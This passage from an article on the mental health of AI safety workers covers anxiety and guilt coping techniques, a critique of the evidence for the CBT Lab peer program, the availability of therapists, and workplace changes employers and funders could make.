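He explains the harm in constant checking with the example of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports and cancels if the forecast looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks. Unlike the danger in flying, the danger of extinction may be real, but refreshing X at midnight doesn't reduce it. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the article reveals no new danger.

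A policy analyst could read two newsletters at nine each morning and ask a colleague to phone if anything needs action sooner. Greenberg advises replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, so if she scrolls in the evening to rest, a walk is a better substitute than another report.

Another of his suggestions comes from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped to popularize CBT. Burns asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and to say where they would set it. Some patients resist treatment because they think the therapist wants their fear at zero, and they don't think it should be. Rodriguez, who had just said that constant fear seemed proportionate to the truth, decided she would turn hers far down but not off. The exercise separates how bad the danger is from how much fear is useful, but it isn't a method for reducing fear.

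Guilt, by contrast, is hard to give up because it often works. A person who has met every deadline since school by calling herself lazy may fear that she would stop working if she were kinder to herself. Greenberg recommends trying other motives on small tasks where failure would do little harm. This person might write her next memo with a colleague whose company she enjoys, or start with the part of a problem that makes her curious, and see whether the work suffers.

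He also recommends acceptance, by which he means no longer mentally fighting the fact that something terrible could happen. He compares it to a patient who accepts that she will probably die and still does everything she can to survive. Greenberg was promoting a self-help book published on the day of the interview. No trial seems to have tested his versions of these techniques on people who fear AI. But they are easy to try, and people can drop them after a month if nothing changes.

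### Peer groups and a missing comparison

Rethink Wellbeing's main program, the CBT Lab, puts people in online groups of about five with a trained volunteer leader. Participants spend four to five hours a week on it for 12 weeks, including exercises at home. The program is free apart from a refundable deposit. Its staff say it can raise productivity by 4 to 8 hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing claims that the 2025 participants gained about 8 working hours, about 6 of them "impactful".

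The 8 hours include both extra working time and higher self-rated productivity. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the same figure for 2024. Participants reported working 2.7 more hours per week, and the organization counted their self-rated productivity gains while working as another 5.2 hours. The calculation covers only the 48 of 59 starters who finished the program and completed the surveys. If the other 11 gained nothing, the average falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4.

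A bigger problem is that nobody knows how participants would have done without the program. In its call for applications for this winter, Rethink Wellbeing refers to a "controlled clinical trial" but acknowledges that the trial had no untreated control group. The trial compared versions of the program with one another and let participants choose between them, according to its registry entry, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*. By its own account, the organization had earlier hoped to run a randomized trial in 2024.

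In *Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026) found moderate improvements in mental health and productivity among 218 participants over three years. But people tend to join such a program when they are doing unusually badly, so many would have improved anyway. Each year's group improved by a similar amount, which is encouraging, but the same bias could have recurred each year. About a third of past participants were also students, whose working hours rise and fall with the academic calendar. Kuhlmeier and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it doesn't show that the program caused the improvements. Their paper has not yet passed peer review.

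The program takes about 54 hours, and it could be worthwhile even if most of the claimed gain isn't real. If the gain lasted, a participant who gained 8 hours a week would recover that time in about seven weeks, and one who gained only one hour a week would need about a year.

Rethink Wellbeing could use a waiting list as a control group by randomly choosing which applicants start now and which start in three months, then comparing the two groups before the second one begins. The trial would need about 130 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, roughly the size of the changes that participants report, and about 500 to detect a difference half that size. Rethink Wellbeing's programs took in about 150 people in 2024, so the smaller trial looks feasible.

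Peer groups also carry a risk if the members already work and live together, because there may be nobody outside the group to notice that they are all becoming more frightened. Several of Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field.

Those friends may not believe that AI is dangerous, and arguing about it tends to push them away. Greenberg suggests talking about the experience instead. Someone who tells a sister "I have to think about this all day and it's getting to me" can ask for sympathy without asking her to accept a forecast about AI. Rodriguez doubted that this would work on some of her relatives, who might just think she was being strange.

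### Are therapists scarce or underused?

One person who works on AI safety got little help from existing therapist directories and wants a vetted network of clinicians who understand the field. Someone in the mental health profession replied that burnout and staff shortages make it nearly impossible to create many more specialists now, and recommended trained lay helpers. The trials of behavioral activation give some support to using lay helpers.

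One coach disagreed that the problem was a shortage of coaches and therapists. An online channel for those who serve effective altruists had 122 members, and a directory listed 80 providers. Outside conferences, the coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from the community in nearly five years, and had taken on fewer than half of those people.

Some of the 80 providers are coaches, who generally aren't qualified to treat depression, and a listed therapist may have a full schedule or lack a license to treat people in the client's state. Rethink Wellbeing gives $100 to $200 an hour as a typical price, so a year of weekly sessions would cost roughly $5,000 to $10,000, which a fellow between grants may not be able to afford. Other people don't know what is available. Rethink Wellbeing's staff say they struggle to reach people who don't read the forums, even though their program is free.

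Therapists could therefore be scarce for a depressed fellow in Manila while salaried staff in San Francisco underuse them. Someone could check this fairly quickly by asking all 80 providers when they could see a new client, where they can practice, what they charge and whether they have treated people who fear AI.

Secrecy may be another obstacle, because some researchers can't discuss their projects with outsiders. A therapist usually doesn't need the details, though. "I saw something at work that frightened me, and I haven't slept properly since" is enough to begin treatment. Employers could help by stating in writing what staff may tell a therapist.

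### What employers and funders can change

With all these remedies, the strained person has to do something, even when her employer is part of the cause. In 2017 Maria Panagioti and colleagues pooled 19 controlled studies of ways to reduce burnout among doctors. Changes that employers made, such as lighter workloads and better schedules, reduced burnout by about 0.45 standard deviations. Training for individual doctors, such as mindfulness courses, reduced it by about 0.18. The comparison is indirect because different studies tested the two approaches, and the results may not carry over from hospitals to AI safety organizations. Still, they are a good reason for employers not to rely on individual training alone.

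Limits on hours needn't reduce output. Greenberg breaks productivity down into time worked, how much gets done per hour, and how important the work is. Someone who works 65 hours at 60% of her best pace does the equivalent of 39 hours at that pace, slightly less than the 40.5 she would do by working 45 hours at 90%. Nobody has measured the point at which longer hours start to reduce alignment researchers' output, and it surely differs between people. A limit also won't mean much if the director sends emails at midnight and praises whoever answers first.

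Staff in small teams may avoid taking leave because they know their colleagues will have to do their work. When one member of a four-person team is away, the other three each have a third more to do. A funder could pay for a few experienced people to fill in across several organizations. If nobody can fill in for a specialist, her manager should postpone some of her work before she leaves, so that she doesn't come back to all of it.

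Short contracts are a problem that mainly funders can fix. Longer contracts cost more per person, but deciding on renewals earlier would cost very little. If a funder promised to decide four months before a grant ended, a researcher would either stop worrying or have time to find another job.

Regular reviews could help people who feel they have never done enough. At the start of each month, a team would agree on what counts as enough, and at the end it would write down what it had finished. The list should include dead ends, since ruling out a bad idea is progress. The review applies Amabile and Kramer's finding that people feel better on days when they make progress, and it works even in a month with nothing to celebrate. People might choose easy tasks just to cross them off, so every few months the team should also ask whether it is still working on the right problem.

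No one seems to have tested any of these changes in AI safety. An organization with eight teams could test one by introducing it in two randomly chosen teams each quarter and tracking sick days, resignations and finished work in all eight. With so few people, the test would detect only large effects, but several organizations could run the same test and pool their results.
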